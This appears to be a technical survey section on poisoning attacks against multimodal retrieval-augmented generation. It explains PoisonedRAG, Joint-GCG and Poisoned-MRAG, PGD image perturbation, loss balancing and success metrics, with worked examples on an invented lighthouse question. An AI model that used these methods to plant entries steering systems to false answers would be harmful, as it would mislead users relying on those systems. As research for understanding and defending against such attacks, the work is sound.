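# Jointly optimizing retrieval and generation in poisoning attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation

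## How multimodal RAG works and what a poisoned entry must do

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design for question-answering systems in which a language model uses documents retrieved for each question as well as what it learned in training. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe its aim as reducing invented facts and keeping answers up to date. Multimodal RAG extends the design to images. Its knowledge base, the collection from which the system retrieves evidence, holds photographs, scanned pages, or pictures with captions. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, generates the answer.

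The knowledge base is a weak point because its contents often come from sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia or the open web. In a poisoning attack, someone plants an entry there to try to make the system answer a chosen question falsely, without touching any of the models. The entry has to influence two different models, one that decides whether it is relevant and another that reads it and writes the answer. An entry that the first model selects as relevant may still have no effect on the answer the second one writes.

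### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks what colour the roof of the lighthouse at Port Ellery is. (The place is invented, and will serve again below.) Long before the question arrives, an embedding model has turned every entry in the knowledge base into a vector, a list of numbers that places entries with similar meaning close together. In the Qwen3-VL embedding models, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, describe, the list has 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. The system turns the question into a vector of the same length and compares it with each entry, usually by cosine similarity:

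cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The retriever sorts the entries by this score and keeps the top k. In the attack experiments discussed here, k is usually between one and five.

Computing the entry vectors in advance makes the search fast, but the embedding model never processes the question and an entry together. Some systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that reorders or filters the retrieved entries. The Qwen3-VL reranker takes the question and one candidate as input and computes a match score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Reranking is slower than vector search, so it runs only on the retriever's shortlist.

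The generator, a vision-language model, then receives the question and the remaining entries and writes its answer word by word. Its input may differ from what the retriever scored. For example, a system can rank an image by its caption but pass on only the image, so false claims in the caption never reach the generator.

### Three ways to index an image

The first design turns the picture into words. A vision-language model writes a caption c for each image, and the retriever compares the question with that caption, using a text encoder T:

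score = cos(T(q), T(c))

Captions lose detail. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 questions about one company's earnings calls. Embedding the slides directly instead of captioning them first raised mean average precision over the top five results by 13 percentage points. The test was small, and the two systems also used different embedding models, which may account for some of the gain. For an attacker, it matters most who writes the caption. The attacker can write it directly if the system copies captions from the source page, but can influence it only through the picture if the system generates it.

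Direct embedding skips the caption. Models such as OpenAI's CLIP have a text encoder T and an image encoder V. Their training on captioned images gives matching pairs a high cosine, so the retriever can compare a written question with a picture I:

score = cos(T(q), V(I))

Here the score is a differentiable function of the pixels themselves, so anyone with the encoder's parameters can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the score.

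A fused embedding represents an image and its text with one vector. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, compute it as a weighted average of CLIP's two outputs, αT(text) + (1 − α)V(image), with α between 0 and 1. The Qwen3-VL models process image and text together to produce one vector. According to *MiMIC* (2026), models that process both together tend to neglect the image, while models that combine separate vectors tend to place a document by its type as much as by its meaning. Under a weighted average, a well-matched caption can make up for a badly matched image, or the reverse, so an attacker has some freedom in how to split the attack between them.

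### The modality gap

Images and texts do not mix evenly in a shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to form separate clusters, and measured it as the difference between the two centres:

gap = mean of image vectors − mean of text vectors

For CLIP, on 5,000 captioned photographs, the difference had a length of 0.82. This is large, because all CLIP vectors have length 1 and two of them can be at most 2 apart. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the starting point of training. An encoder with random weights already maps its outputs into a narrow cone, two encoders start with different cones, and the usual training objective preserves the distance between them. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) summarizes other geometric explanations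 from later work.

A written question lies in the text cluster, so text entries have an advantage over pictures. In one example from *Closing the Modality Gap*, a photograph of Mount Fuji ranked below an unrelated sentence praising a paper when the query was the mountain's name. *Chaos in the Text* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that newer retrievers built on vision-language models still favour text. This puts a planted picture at a disadvantage when it competes with text, but in a knowledge base made only of images, every entry is affected equally and the ranking hardly changes.

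### The two conditions

Let q be the target question, t the answer the attacker wants, D the clean knowledge base and p the poisoned entry. Let Rₖ(q, D ∪ {p}) be the k entries the retriever returns for q after p is added to D, and let G(q, C) be the generator's answer to q given context C. The attack needs the following.

Retrieval condition: p ∈ Rₖ(q, D ∪ {p})

Generation condition: G(q, C) = t, for the retrieved context C that contains p

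The retrieval condition holds when p scores higher than the k-th best clean entry. If the system has a reranker, p must also remain in the results after reranking. The equals sign in the generation condition means "has the same meaning as", since a generator can phrase one answer in many ways.

Both conditions come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025), an attack on text-only systems. The researchers planted five short texts per question among millions of clean ones and, on one set of questions, got the answer they wanted 97% of the time. They also found that the conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question matches it very well but contains no answer. They therefore split each text into one part for retrieval and another for the answer.

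Zou and colleagues state the generation condition more narrowly, requiring p to produce the answer when it is the only entry in the context. They expect it to keep working alongside other entries. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply this condition to image-text pairs in *Poisoned-MRAG* and also require p to outscore every clean entry, which is stricter than requiring a place in the top three. The narrower condition is exactly what the attack needs when k is one, but it is only an approximation when k is larger, because a clean entry retrieved with p may contradict it. The approximation works well in both studies partly because each planted five entries per question and retrieved no more than five, so poisoned entries could fill the whole context.

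### A worked example

In the Port Ellery example, the roof is red, and the attacker wants the system to answer "green". The retriever returns the two highest-scoring entries. The top three clean entries score 0.74, 0.69 and 0.55, so a planted entry is retrieved if it scores above 0.69. The attacker tries three entries, one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Planted entry | Cosine score | In the top two? | Answer with the entry in context | Outcome |
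|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an ordinary photo of the lighthouse, with the user's question as its caption | 0.83 | Yes | Red | Retrieved but harmless |
| B: a notice that the harbour board has painted all its roofs green | 0.46 | No | Green | Persuasive but never retrieved |
| C: a photo of the lighthouse with the roof altered to green | 0.76 | Yes | Green | The attack succeeds |

Entry C scores lower than entry A, but this does not hurt the attack, because an entry only has to pass the similarity threshold to be retrieved. An attacker who knew that the threshold was 0.69 could give up a good deal of similarity to make the entry more persuasive. Usually the attacker cannot see the clean entries, so they do not know the threshold and have to aim for high similarity.

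Zou and colleagues tested the two parts of their attack separately and together. On the Natural Questions dataset, planting only the question filled all five retrieved places with poison but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. A false passage with nothing added to aid retrieval took 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Combining the two took 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of questions. But on HotpotQA, another question set, the false passage alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A persuasive passage about the right subject tends to resemble the question anyway, so getting retrieved and producing the attacker's answer conflict in some collections and barely at all in others.

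### Why attackers minimize two losses instead

The attacker's actual goal is easy to write down. Over M target questions, with a set P of planted entries, it is to maximize

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[G(qᵢ, Rₖ(qᵢ, D ∪ P)) = tᵢ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The usual way to optimize an image is to calculate how the goal changes when each pixel changes slightly, and then to move the pixels in the helpful direction. With this goal the calculation gives nothing to follow. Take an image that scores 0.46, like entry B. A small change to its pixels might lift the score to 0.47, but the top two entries stay the same, the answer stays the same, and the goal stays at 0. It can move only when the score crosses 0.69, and there it jumps. The generator's final choice of words causes the same trouble. The probability of "green" might climb from 5% to 40% while the system goes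 on answering "red". The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Attackers therefore replace the goal with two quantities that change smoothly. A typical retrieval loss, with E for the embedding model, is

retrieval loss = 1 − cos(E(q), E(p))

and the generation loss is the cross-entropy of the wanted answer, whose words (strictly, tokens) are t₁, t₂ and so on:

generation loss = −Σⱼ log Pr(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, q, C)

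The retrieval loss falls as the entry moves closer to the question, and the generation loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. In split construction, the attacker lowers each loss with a different part of the entry. In joint optimization, the attacker lowers both by changing the same pixels or words, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses. Using these losses in place of the attack's actual goals has two drawbacks. The retrieval loss keeps rewarding similarity well after the entry has passed the retrieval threshold, which can divert pixels from the generation task for no benefit. The generation loss needs a context C that the attacker may not know. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), which attacks systems that store document pages as images, fills the remaining k − 1 places with random pages from a similar collection.

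### Projected gradient descent and the perturbation budget

Once the losses have gradients, the standard tool for changing an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the reference attack on image classifiers. Starting from an ordinary image x₀, the attacker repeats one update:

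xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ − η · sign(∇L(xₙ)))

Here L is the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, up or down, so that all of them move by the same small step η. The projection Π then pushes back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, because they raise a classifier's loss where a poisoner lowers one.)

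The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. Shereen and colleagues use this budget and run 250 steps. Their first steps are about a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value can reach its limit early, and the remaining steps mostly determine which values should increase and which should decrease. Liu and colleagues allow changes of up to 32/255, about 13% of the range.

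Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. Their models classified handwritten digits and small photographs, each with a single loss, so the result is weak evidence about an image that must work against two large models at once. The budget is also only a rough measure of how suspicious an image looks, because repainting a roof exceeds a limit of 8/255 but may still look natural.

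### What the attacker knows and which questions are the target

PGD uses gradients, which can't be calculated without the model's parameters, so the choice of method depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters of all the models and can calculate both losses. With retriever-only access, the attacker can calculate the retrieval loss but must satisfy the generation condition some other way. This case is realistic because many systems combine a public embedding model with a commercial generator whose parameters are secret. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't know the parameters of either the retriever or the generator.

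Names for the same attack setting vary between papers, which makes results easy to misread. The "white-box" attack in *PoisonedRAG* uses only the retriever's parameters, and Liu and colleagues call this setting "full access".

A black-box attacker can still run PGD on surrogates for the unknown models and hope that the finished image works on the real system. Shereen and colleagues test this with one surrogate pair and with several models at once, to improve the odds that the target resembles one of them. Alternatively, the attacker can do without gradients and have an image generator or editor produce the entry. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with no access to the retriever, captioner, generator or prompts. Even in the strictest of these settings, the attacker can add something to the knowledge base and, in a targeted attack, usually knows the question in advance.

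A targeted attack aims at one query or a chosen group of queries, for example to spread a false claim on one subject, while a universal attack aims at every query. Since no single false claim fits every question, the universal attack in *One Pic is All it Takes* tries to stop the system from giving useful answers. Its retrieval condition is also harder to meet, because one vector must lie close to the vectors of all the questions users may ask.

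### Three success rates

Two conditions can fail separately, and one number cannot show which of them did. Let pᵢ be the entry planted for question qᵢ, D′ the poisoned knowledge base, and aᵢ = G(qᵢ, Rₖ(qᵢ, D′)) the system's answer. The three rates are:

Retrieval success rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ∈ Rₖ(qᵢ, D′)]

Answer success given retrieval = Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ∈ Rₖ(qᵢ, D′) and aᵢ = tᵢ] / Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ∈ Rₖ(qᵢ, D′)]

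End-to-end success rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = tᵢ]

If the retriever returns the poisoned entry for 80 of 100 questions, and the generator gives the attacker's answer for 60 of those 80, the retrieval rate is 80%, the generation success rate after retrieval is 75%, and the overall success rate is 60%. The overall rate is the product of the other two if the system never gives the attacker's answer when the poisoned entry was not retrieved.

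Many researchers instead estimate the middle rate by putting the poisoned entry directly into the context for all M questions, whether or not the retriever would have returned it. This isolates the generator, but the product rule then holds only approximately, because the entries that the retriever tends to return may be more or less persuasive than the others.

Papers commonly label the retrieval rate ASR-R, for attack success rate in retrieval. The meaning of ASR-G, for generation, varies between papers. *Poisoned-MRAG* uses it for the end-to-end rate. *Vis-Poison* uses it for the success rate when the poisoned image is placed in the context, and uses plain ASR for the end-to-end rate. Shereen and colleagues use it for the average similarity between the system's response and the one the attacker wants, which is not a share of questions. ASR-G scores from different papers therefore can't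 be compared without checking the definitions.

The papers also differ in how they test whether an answer matches. Zou and colleagues check whether the response contains the target answer as a string, while *Poisoned-MRAG* and *Vis-Poison* use a language model as judge. When Zou and colleagues checked their string test by hand, the success rate of their black-box attack against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, so a gap of a few points between two attacks may come from the scoring alone.

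## Joint-GCG optimizes one text for both goals

The clearest comparison between split construction and joint optimization comes from attacks on text-only RAG, because researchers have run both on the same questions. *PoisonedRAG* is the standard example of split construction. Joint-GCG starts from the same kind of text and adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen to work on the retriever and the generator at once.

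### PoisonedRAG's split document

Zou and colleagues write their two-part text as

P = S ⊕ I

where ⊕ joins two texts end to end, S is the part for retrieval and I the part for the answer. The researchers produce I first. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, then answers the question with that passage as its only context. If the wrong answer does not come out, the model writes another passage. On average this took fewer than three attempts.

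For S, an attacker who cannot see the retriever uses the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can start from the question and swap tokens to bring the embedding of S ⊕ I closer to the question's embedding. The swaps usually changed little, but they could make the attack less successful. On the MS MARCO question set, with Llama 2 13B as the generator, they raised the share of retrieved texts that were poisoned from 89% to 94%, but the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 74%. With the seven other generators, the success rate changed by at most four points. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swaps slightly damage the meaning of the text, and that the unaltered question also helps to steer the generator.

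### Joint-GCG's three parts

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) keeps the question and the false passage and puts 32 extra tokens in front of them. The attack assumes white-box access to both the retriever and the generator. Its search builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding token strings that push a language model towards a chosen output. Because tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much swapping in each vocabulary token at each position would change the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of promising swaps and keeps the best one.

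This is awkward to do for two models at once because the retriever and the generator have different vocabularies and split the same text into different tokens. Their tables of estimates therefore have different shapes and can't simply be added together.

Vocabulary mapping deals with the columns of the table. The researchers train a small network on the tokens that both vocabularies share, to convert the generator's vector for a token into the retriever's. They then express each retriever token as a weighted mix of converted generator tokens. The weights form a matrix that translates the retriever's gradient into the generator's vocabulary. For shared tokens held out of training, the converted vector's nearest neighbour was the right token 98% of the time. Plain linear regression reached 95%, which means much of this step is easy. Training takes about two hours on one GPU for each pair of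 models.

Token alignment matches up the rows. Suppose the retriever splits "lighthouse" into "light" and "house", while the generator keeps it as one token. Joint-GCG assigns each retriever token's gradient to each of its characters, then averages over the characters in each generator token, so "lighthouse" receives the mean of the two gradients. Wang and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that converts the generator's tokens and feeds them straight into the retriever. Alignment raised the success rate from 81% to 92% on Natural Questions (NQ), but by only two percentage points on each of two other question sets.

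The third part sets the balance between the goals. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · 1[p ∈ Rₖ] · L_gen + α · L_ret

where L_ret is the negative cosine similarity and L_gen the cross-entropy of the wanted answer, given the texts the retriever actually returns. The weight α depends on how far the poisoned text leads the best clean one:

m = (cosine of the poisoned text − cosine of the best clean text) / average gap between neighbouring results

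α = 1 − 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

With the clean scores from the Port Ellery example (0.74, 0.69 and 0.55), the average gap is 0.095. A poisoned text at 0.60 gives α = 0.81, so the search works mostly on retrieval. At 0.83, α drops to 0.28 and the search shifts toward the answer. These weights use the formula from the AAAI version by Wang and colleagues. The 2025 version has the opposite sign, probably a misprint, which would put more weight on retrieval as retrieval became more secure.

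The indicator in the loss is also odd because, as written, it can favor a swap that pushes the text out of the top k. Such a swap sets the generation term to zero, and since cross-entropy is never negative, this can lower the total loss. Joint-GCG's retrieval rates of 99% to 100% suggest that this rarely happens in practice, or that the code handles the indicator differently.

### How much the joint search gains

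Wang and colleagues planted one text for each of 100 questions from each of three question sets, and the retriever returned five texts per question. They compared Joint-GCG with GCG on the generator alone and with LIAR, a 2024 attack that gives half of its tokens and half of its steps to each model. LIAR is the most informative comparison because it uses split construction with gradients from both models. Each method had 64 steps. The table shows averages over two generators, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

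| Retriever, question set | Retrieval rate, GCG | End-to-end success, GCG | End-to-end success, LIAR | End-to-end success, Joint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 95.8% | 90.5% | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| Contriever, NQ | 72.0% | 71.0% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 73.7% | 67.5% | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| BGE, NQ | 97.3% | 95.0% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
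| BGE, HotpotQA | 100% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.0% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report gains over earlier methods of up to 25% and 5% on average, meaning percentage points. Both 25-point gains, from 70% to 95% and from 67% to 92%, are over generator-only GCG. The largest gain over LIAR is 9 points. Across the twelve combinations of retriever, generator and question set, Joint-GCG beats GCG by an average of 9.1 points, LIAR by 3.7, and the better of the two in each combination by 2.4, or two to three questions in a set of 100.

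Joint-GCG's large gains all came where generator-only GCG left the text out of the top five for more than a quarter of the questions. Where GCG's texts were retrieved at least 94% of the time, Joint-GCG added between 0 and 7 points. But low retrieval does not always mean that the two goals conflict. On MS MARCO with BGE, the retriever returned only 70% of the texts before any optimization, so retrieval was already low and the generator-only search failed to fix it.

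LIAR, which splits its tokens and steps between retrieval and generation, did worse than GCG with BGE on NQ and HotpotQA. Retrieval was nearly certain there anyway, so LIAR presumably used half of its tokens and steps on a condition that already held. More computation removes much of this disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues gave LIAR 128 steps, so that it had as many generator steps as Joint-GCG, it averaged 94.8% with Contriever against Joint-GCG's 95.5%, and it was ahead in one of six cases. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the generator is by far the larger model. These results suggest that joint optimization is faster but hardly more effective.

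A separate group's results are consistent with this. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026), a study of a defence, tested the attacks on undefended systems with several retrievers and generators. Joint-GCG succeeded on 90% of NQ questions, compared with 61% for PoisonedRAG, but the two were within three points on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG had five planted texts per question in these tests, so the two attacks' budgets may not have been equal.

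### Which parts matter

Joint-GCG uses the combined gradient to propose token swaps and the combined loss to choose among them. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each, using Contriever. Without vocabulary mapping and token alignment, the search used only the generator's gradient to propose swaps, and success fell by an average of 1.1 points over the six cases (they report 2% in their text). Without the retrieval loss in the choice among swaps, success fell by 3.3 points. Removing both leaves ordinary GCG, and success on NQ fell by 20 to 25 points.

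So either half alone provides most of the benefit. Merging the gradients is the most elaborate part of the method, but an attacker could skip it, check each candidate's similarity, and succeed on only about one fewer question in a hundred. The adaptive weight did as well as or better than every fixed weight the researchers tried.

### Transfer to unseen models

Wang and colleagues call the transfer to other models unprecedented. The right baseline is the unoptimized text, which already contains the question and a false passage. On MS MARCO, texts optimized for BGE reached Contriever's top five 96% of the time, compared with 98% for unoptimized texts. Texts optimized for Contriever reached BGE's top five 87% of the time, compared with 70% for unoptimized texts. But generator-only GCG, which has no retrieval loss, reached 84%, so most of that gain does not seem to come from optimizing for retrieval.

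Transfer between generators is weaker. Texts optimized for Llama 3 succeeded on 41% of questions with Qwen2, and texts optimized for Qwen2 also succeeded on 41% with Llama 3. The success rates were 27% and 31% for unoptimized texts, and 92% and 87% for optimized texts on their intended models. The gain against GPT-4o was 2 percentage points.

The attack also depends on knowing the clean texts that will appear beside the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see them, since many RAG systems cite their sources. When they used invented texts instead of the real results while optimizing the tokens, success with Contriever and Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% without optimization. The retrieval rate stayed at 100%, but the model gave the attacker's answer less often because the tokens had adapted to one particular context.

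Preprocessing can also break the retrieval condition, because many systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. With 128-token chunks, the median was 30% for Joint-GCG and 32% for PoisonedRAG. Their attack, which includes chunking in its objective, kept 81%.

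### When a combined step makes retrieval worse

The mathematics behind Joint-GCG applies to any kind of entry. Let x be whatever the attacker can change, and let g_ret and g_gen be the gradients of the two losses. A weighted sum

L(x) = α L_ret(x) + (1 − α) L_gen(x)

leads to the step x − η[α g_ret + (1 − α) g_gen]. For a small step size η, the retrieval loss changes by approximately

ΔL_ret ≈ −η [α ‖g_ret‖² + (1 − α) g_ret · g_gen]

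The α term always lowers the retrieval loss. The other term raises it if the inner product g_ret · g_gen is negative, which means that the two goals pull x in partly opposite directions. Retrieval gets worse overall when

g_ret · g_gen < −(α / (1 − α)) ‖g_ret‖²

Mild disagreement is therefore harmless. Disagreement becomes a problem when the generation gradient is both large and opposed to the retrieval gradient. It will often be large, because cross-entropy has no upper limit while a cosine can only range from −1 to 1, so generation can have more influence than retrieval even when the two are weighted equally.

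Here is an illustration with made-up functions of two variables, u and v:

cosine = 0.80 − 0.1[(u − 2)² + v²], with L_ret = 1 − cosine

L_gen = 0.5(u² + v²)

The best point for retrieval is (2, 0), and the best point for generation is (0, 0). The entry starts at (1, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.675, just short of the 0.69 it has to beat in the Port Ellery example, and the probability of "green" is e^(−0.625), or 54%. The gradients are g_ret = (−0.2, 0.1) and g_gen = (1, 0.5), so their inner product is −0.15 and ‖g_ret‖² is 0.05. With α = 0.5, a small step makes retrieval worse if the inner product is below −0.05, as it is here. A step of size 0.1 moves the entry to (0.96, 0.47), which raises the probability of "green" to 56% but lowers the cosine to 0.670. Retrieval would improve only with α above 0.75.

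One remedy, called PCGrad, is to remove the conflicting part of a gradient before adding it. In the illustration, this turns g_gen into (0.4, 0.8), which is perpendicular to g_ret, so a step along it leaves the cosine unchanged to first order. *DisarmRAG* (2025) uses PCGrad for a different conflict, between the gradients for several target questions when the attacker edits the retriever itself.

### Why a threshold fits top-k retrieval

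The attacker can also treat retrieval as a requirement instead of something to maximize:

minimize L_gen(x) subject to cos(E(q), E(x)) ≥ τ

where τ lies just above the score of the k-th best clean entry. This fits top-k retrieval, because an entry only has to pass the similarity threshold.

In the illustration, let τ be 0.70 and suppose that the generator chooses between "red" and "green", giving whichever is more probable. The searches end here:

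| Method | Final (u, v) | Cosine | Retrieved? | Probability of "green" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | (0.33, 0) | 0.52 | No | 95% | Never seen by the generator |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.9 | (1.29, 0) | 0.75 | Yes | 44% | The answer is "red" |
| Threshold, τ = 0.70 | (1, 0) | 0.70 | Yes | 61% | The answer is "green" |

Only weights between about 0.82 and 0.88 would meet both conditions. The problem statement doesn't indicate this range, which changes with every question because the clean competitors change.

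These functions are convex (bowl-shaped), so a suitable weight at least exists. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that one may not exist for non-convex functions. Their example is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. Every fixed weight puts the solution at one end of the interval, but the correct answer lies in between. Losses computed through neural networks are not convex, so an attacker may face the same problem.

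A standard way to enforce the threshold is to let the weight adjust itself. The attacker minimizes L_gen + λ(τ − cosine) and updates λ after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(τ − cosine))

with a small step size ρ. The weight λ grows while the entry scores below τ and shrinks, eventually to zero, while it scores above. Joint-GCG's α behaves in a similar way, but it never reaches zero, and it measures the lead over the best clean text, not the k-th best. Wang and colleagues have a reason for aiming high, since they found that texts nearer the top of the results influence the answer more. A threshold at the k-th score can therefore be too low, and an attacker might set τ at the best clean score instead. Either way the attacker needs an estimate of those scores, and without one the weighted sum looks more reasonable.

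### Learning from rewards instead of gradients

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, combine the goals by fine-tuning a small language model to write poisoned texts, without calculating gradients through the retriever or the generator. They score each text with surrogate models, using a reward that adds up similarity to the question, success in producing the wanted answer, robustness to rephrased questions, and fluency. During training they also cut texts at random points and reward the better fragment, to prepare for chunking.

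Because a reward does not need to be differentiable, Hu and colleagues can set it to 1 if the surrogate's response contains the wanted answer and 0 if it does not. Gradient methods have to replace this jump with a smooth approximation. The texts that Hu and colleagues created without access to the target system succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books with Llama 3 8B as the generator. The best of four earlier attacks, which included Joint-GCG and PoisonedRAG, reached 54%.

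The fixed sum remains a weak point. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for the answer, retrieval fell from 100% to 5%, even though they kept the retrieval reward. The texts also became more predictable, so the fluency reward may have dominated the sum.

### What changes with pixels

If x is an image, the attacker needs only one of Joint-GCG's three parts, the one that balances the two goals. The retriever and the generator may resize or crop the image differently, but the attacker can compute both gradients with respect to the same original pixels. The gradients then have the same shape, so the attacker can add them directly.

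The first-order formula also becomes a better guide. Swapping a token is a jump, so Joint-GCG has to test its candidates one by one, whereas PGD moves every pixel a little at each step. Because PGD keeps only the sign of the combined gradient, the change becomes

ΔL_ret ≈ −η g_ret · sign(α g_ret + (1 − α) g_gen)

Where the two goals' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the pixel moves a full step in the direction that helps the goal with the larger weighted gradient and hurts the other. Retrieval gets worse if the pixels moved against it affect the retrieval loss more than the pixels moved in its favor. In the illustration, the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.3), its signs are (1, 1), and the retrieval loss rises again.

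However, attacks that use images start at a disadvantage. Joint-GCG's texts contain the question and a false claim before optimization, and in that form they succeeded on 27% to 60% of questions. An ordinary photograph with no caption contains neither, and the perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change each pixel to compensate.

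## Poisoned-MRAG uses the image for retrieval and the caption for the answer

A caption removes most of that disadvantage, because it can contain both the question and a false claim. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues published Poisoned-MRAG, later renamed MRAG-Corrupter, which they describe as the first knowledge poisoning attack on multimodal RAG. It applies PoisonedRAG's split construction to image-text pairs. The caption has to make the generator give the false answer, and the image has to help the retriever find the pair.

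In the attacked systems, a user uploads a photograph and asks a question that the photograph alone can't answer. The retriever then searches a collection of Wikipedia pictures and their accompanying text. To adapt the earlier example, suppose the user uploads a photo of the Port Ellery lighthouse and asks which harbour it stands in. The attacker wants the system to answer "Saltby", another invented harbour with its own lighthouse.

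### Building a poisoned pair

The attacker starts with the text, much as in PoisonedRAG. A surrogate vision-language model writes a description that supports the false answer, and revises it until a surrogate answers "Saltby" when given the description as context. The attacker never uses the real generator, and assumes that a description that misleads one capable model will also mislead another.

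Next, the attacker puts the user's question in front of the description to help retrieval, again as in PoisonedRAG.

The last step is to prepare the image, and the attack has two versions of this step, dirty-label and clean-label. The names come from research on poisoned training data, where "dirty" means that a label is wrong for its image and "clean" means that it is correct.

In the dirty-label version, the attacker plants the user's own photograph of the Port Ellery lighthouse with a caption about Saltby. The attacker needs no knowledge of the retriever, because any reasonable embedding model will place an image next to its exact copy. But anyone who knows the lighthouse can see that the caption is wrong.

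In the clean-label version, the attacker chooses an image that fits the false text, such as a photo of the Saltby lighthouse, and slightly changes its pixels with PGD to move the image-text pair closer to the query. The pair looks consistent to a human reader. This version needs retriever-only access because PGD uses the retriever's parameters, while the dirty-label version works with black-box access.

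### How a copied photo makes up for a weaker caption

The attack benefits from the way the retriever combines images and text. Liu and colleagues use CLIP-SF, a retriever that Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniIR*, built by fine-tuning CLIP for searches that mix the two. ("SF" stands for score-level fusion.) It adds the image vector and the text vector on each side. With V for the image encoder and T for the text encoder, a query with photo x and question s, and an entry with image I and caption c, the two fused vectors are

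f(query) = V(x) + T(s)

f(entry) = V(I) + T(c)

and the score is their inner product, which expands into four terms:

score = V(x)·V(I) + T(s)·T(c) + V(x)·T(c) + T(s)·V(I)

The formula can weight each vector, but Wei and colleagues set all the weights to 1 by default. The first two terms compare photo with photo and text with text. The last two compare photo with text, and the modality gap keeps them small.

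The table applies the formula to the lighthouse query with invented numbers. Each separate vector has length 1, so every term is a cosine.

| Entry | Photo–photo | Question–caption | User's photo–caption | Question–entry's photo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean pair: article on the Port Ellery lighthouse, with a different photo | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.92 |
| False description, Saltby photo | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
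| False description, user's photo copied | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| Question and false description, Saltby photo | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| Question and false description, Saltby photo after PGD | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 2.11 |
| Question and false description, user's photo copied | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 2.28 |

The false description is less relevant than the genuine article, scoring 0.74 against 0.94 on the two terms that involve the caption. With an ordinary photo of Saltby, the poisoned pair scores clearly lower than the clean pair. The copied photo raises its two image terms to 1.22, against 0.98 for the clean pair, and this gain of 0.24 exceeds the caption's shortfall of 0.20. The attacker can therefore write the caption almost entirely to influence the generator's answer.

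The dirty-label attack also adds the question to the caption, which leaves a large margin (2.28 against 1.92). In effect, the attack meets the retrieval condition twice, once with the photo and once with the question.

The formula also makes clear what PGD does in the clean-label version. Only two of the four terms contain the planted image, and together they equal

[V(x) + T(s)] · V(I)

The caption does not appear here, so it has no effect on the direction in which PGD moves the pixels. It only determines how far they have to go. In the example, the question and false description contribute 1.06, so the image has to contribute more than 0.86 to beat the best clean pair. The untouched Saltby photo contributes 0.80 and the perturbed one 1.05. (If the retriever divides by the length of the fused vector, as cosine similarity does, the caption has some influence on the direction too.)

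An image can score higher in retrieval than a copy of the user's photo. The image terms are largest when V(I) points halfway between the embeddings of the photo and the question. Their sum is then the length of V(x) + T(s), which is √(2 + 2 × 0.22), or about 1.56, compared with 1.22 for the copy. PGD may not get close to that point, because it starts from a different picture and has to stay within the perturbation budget.

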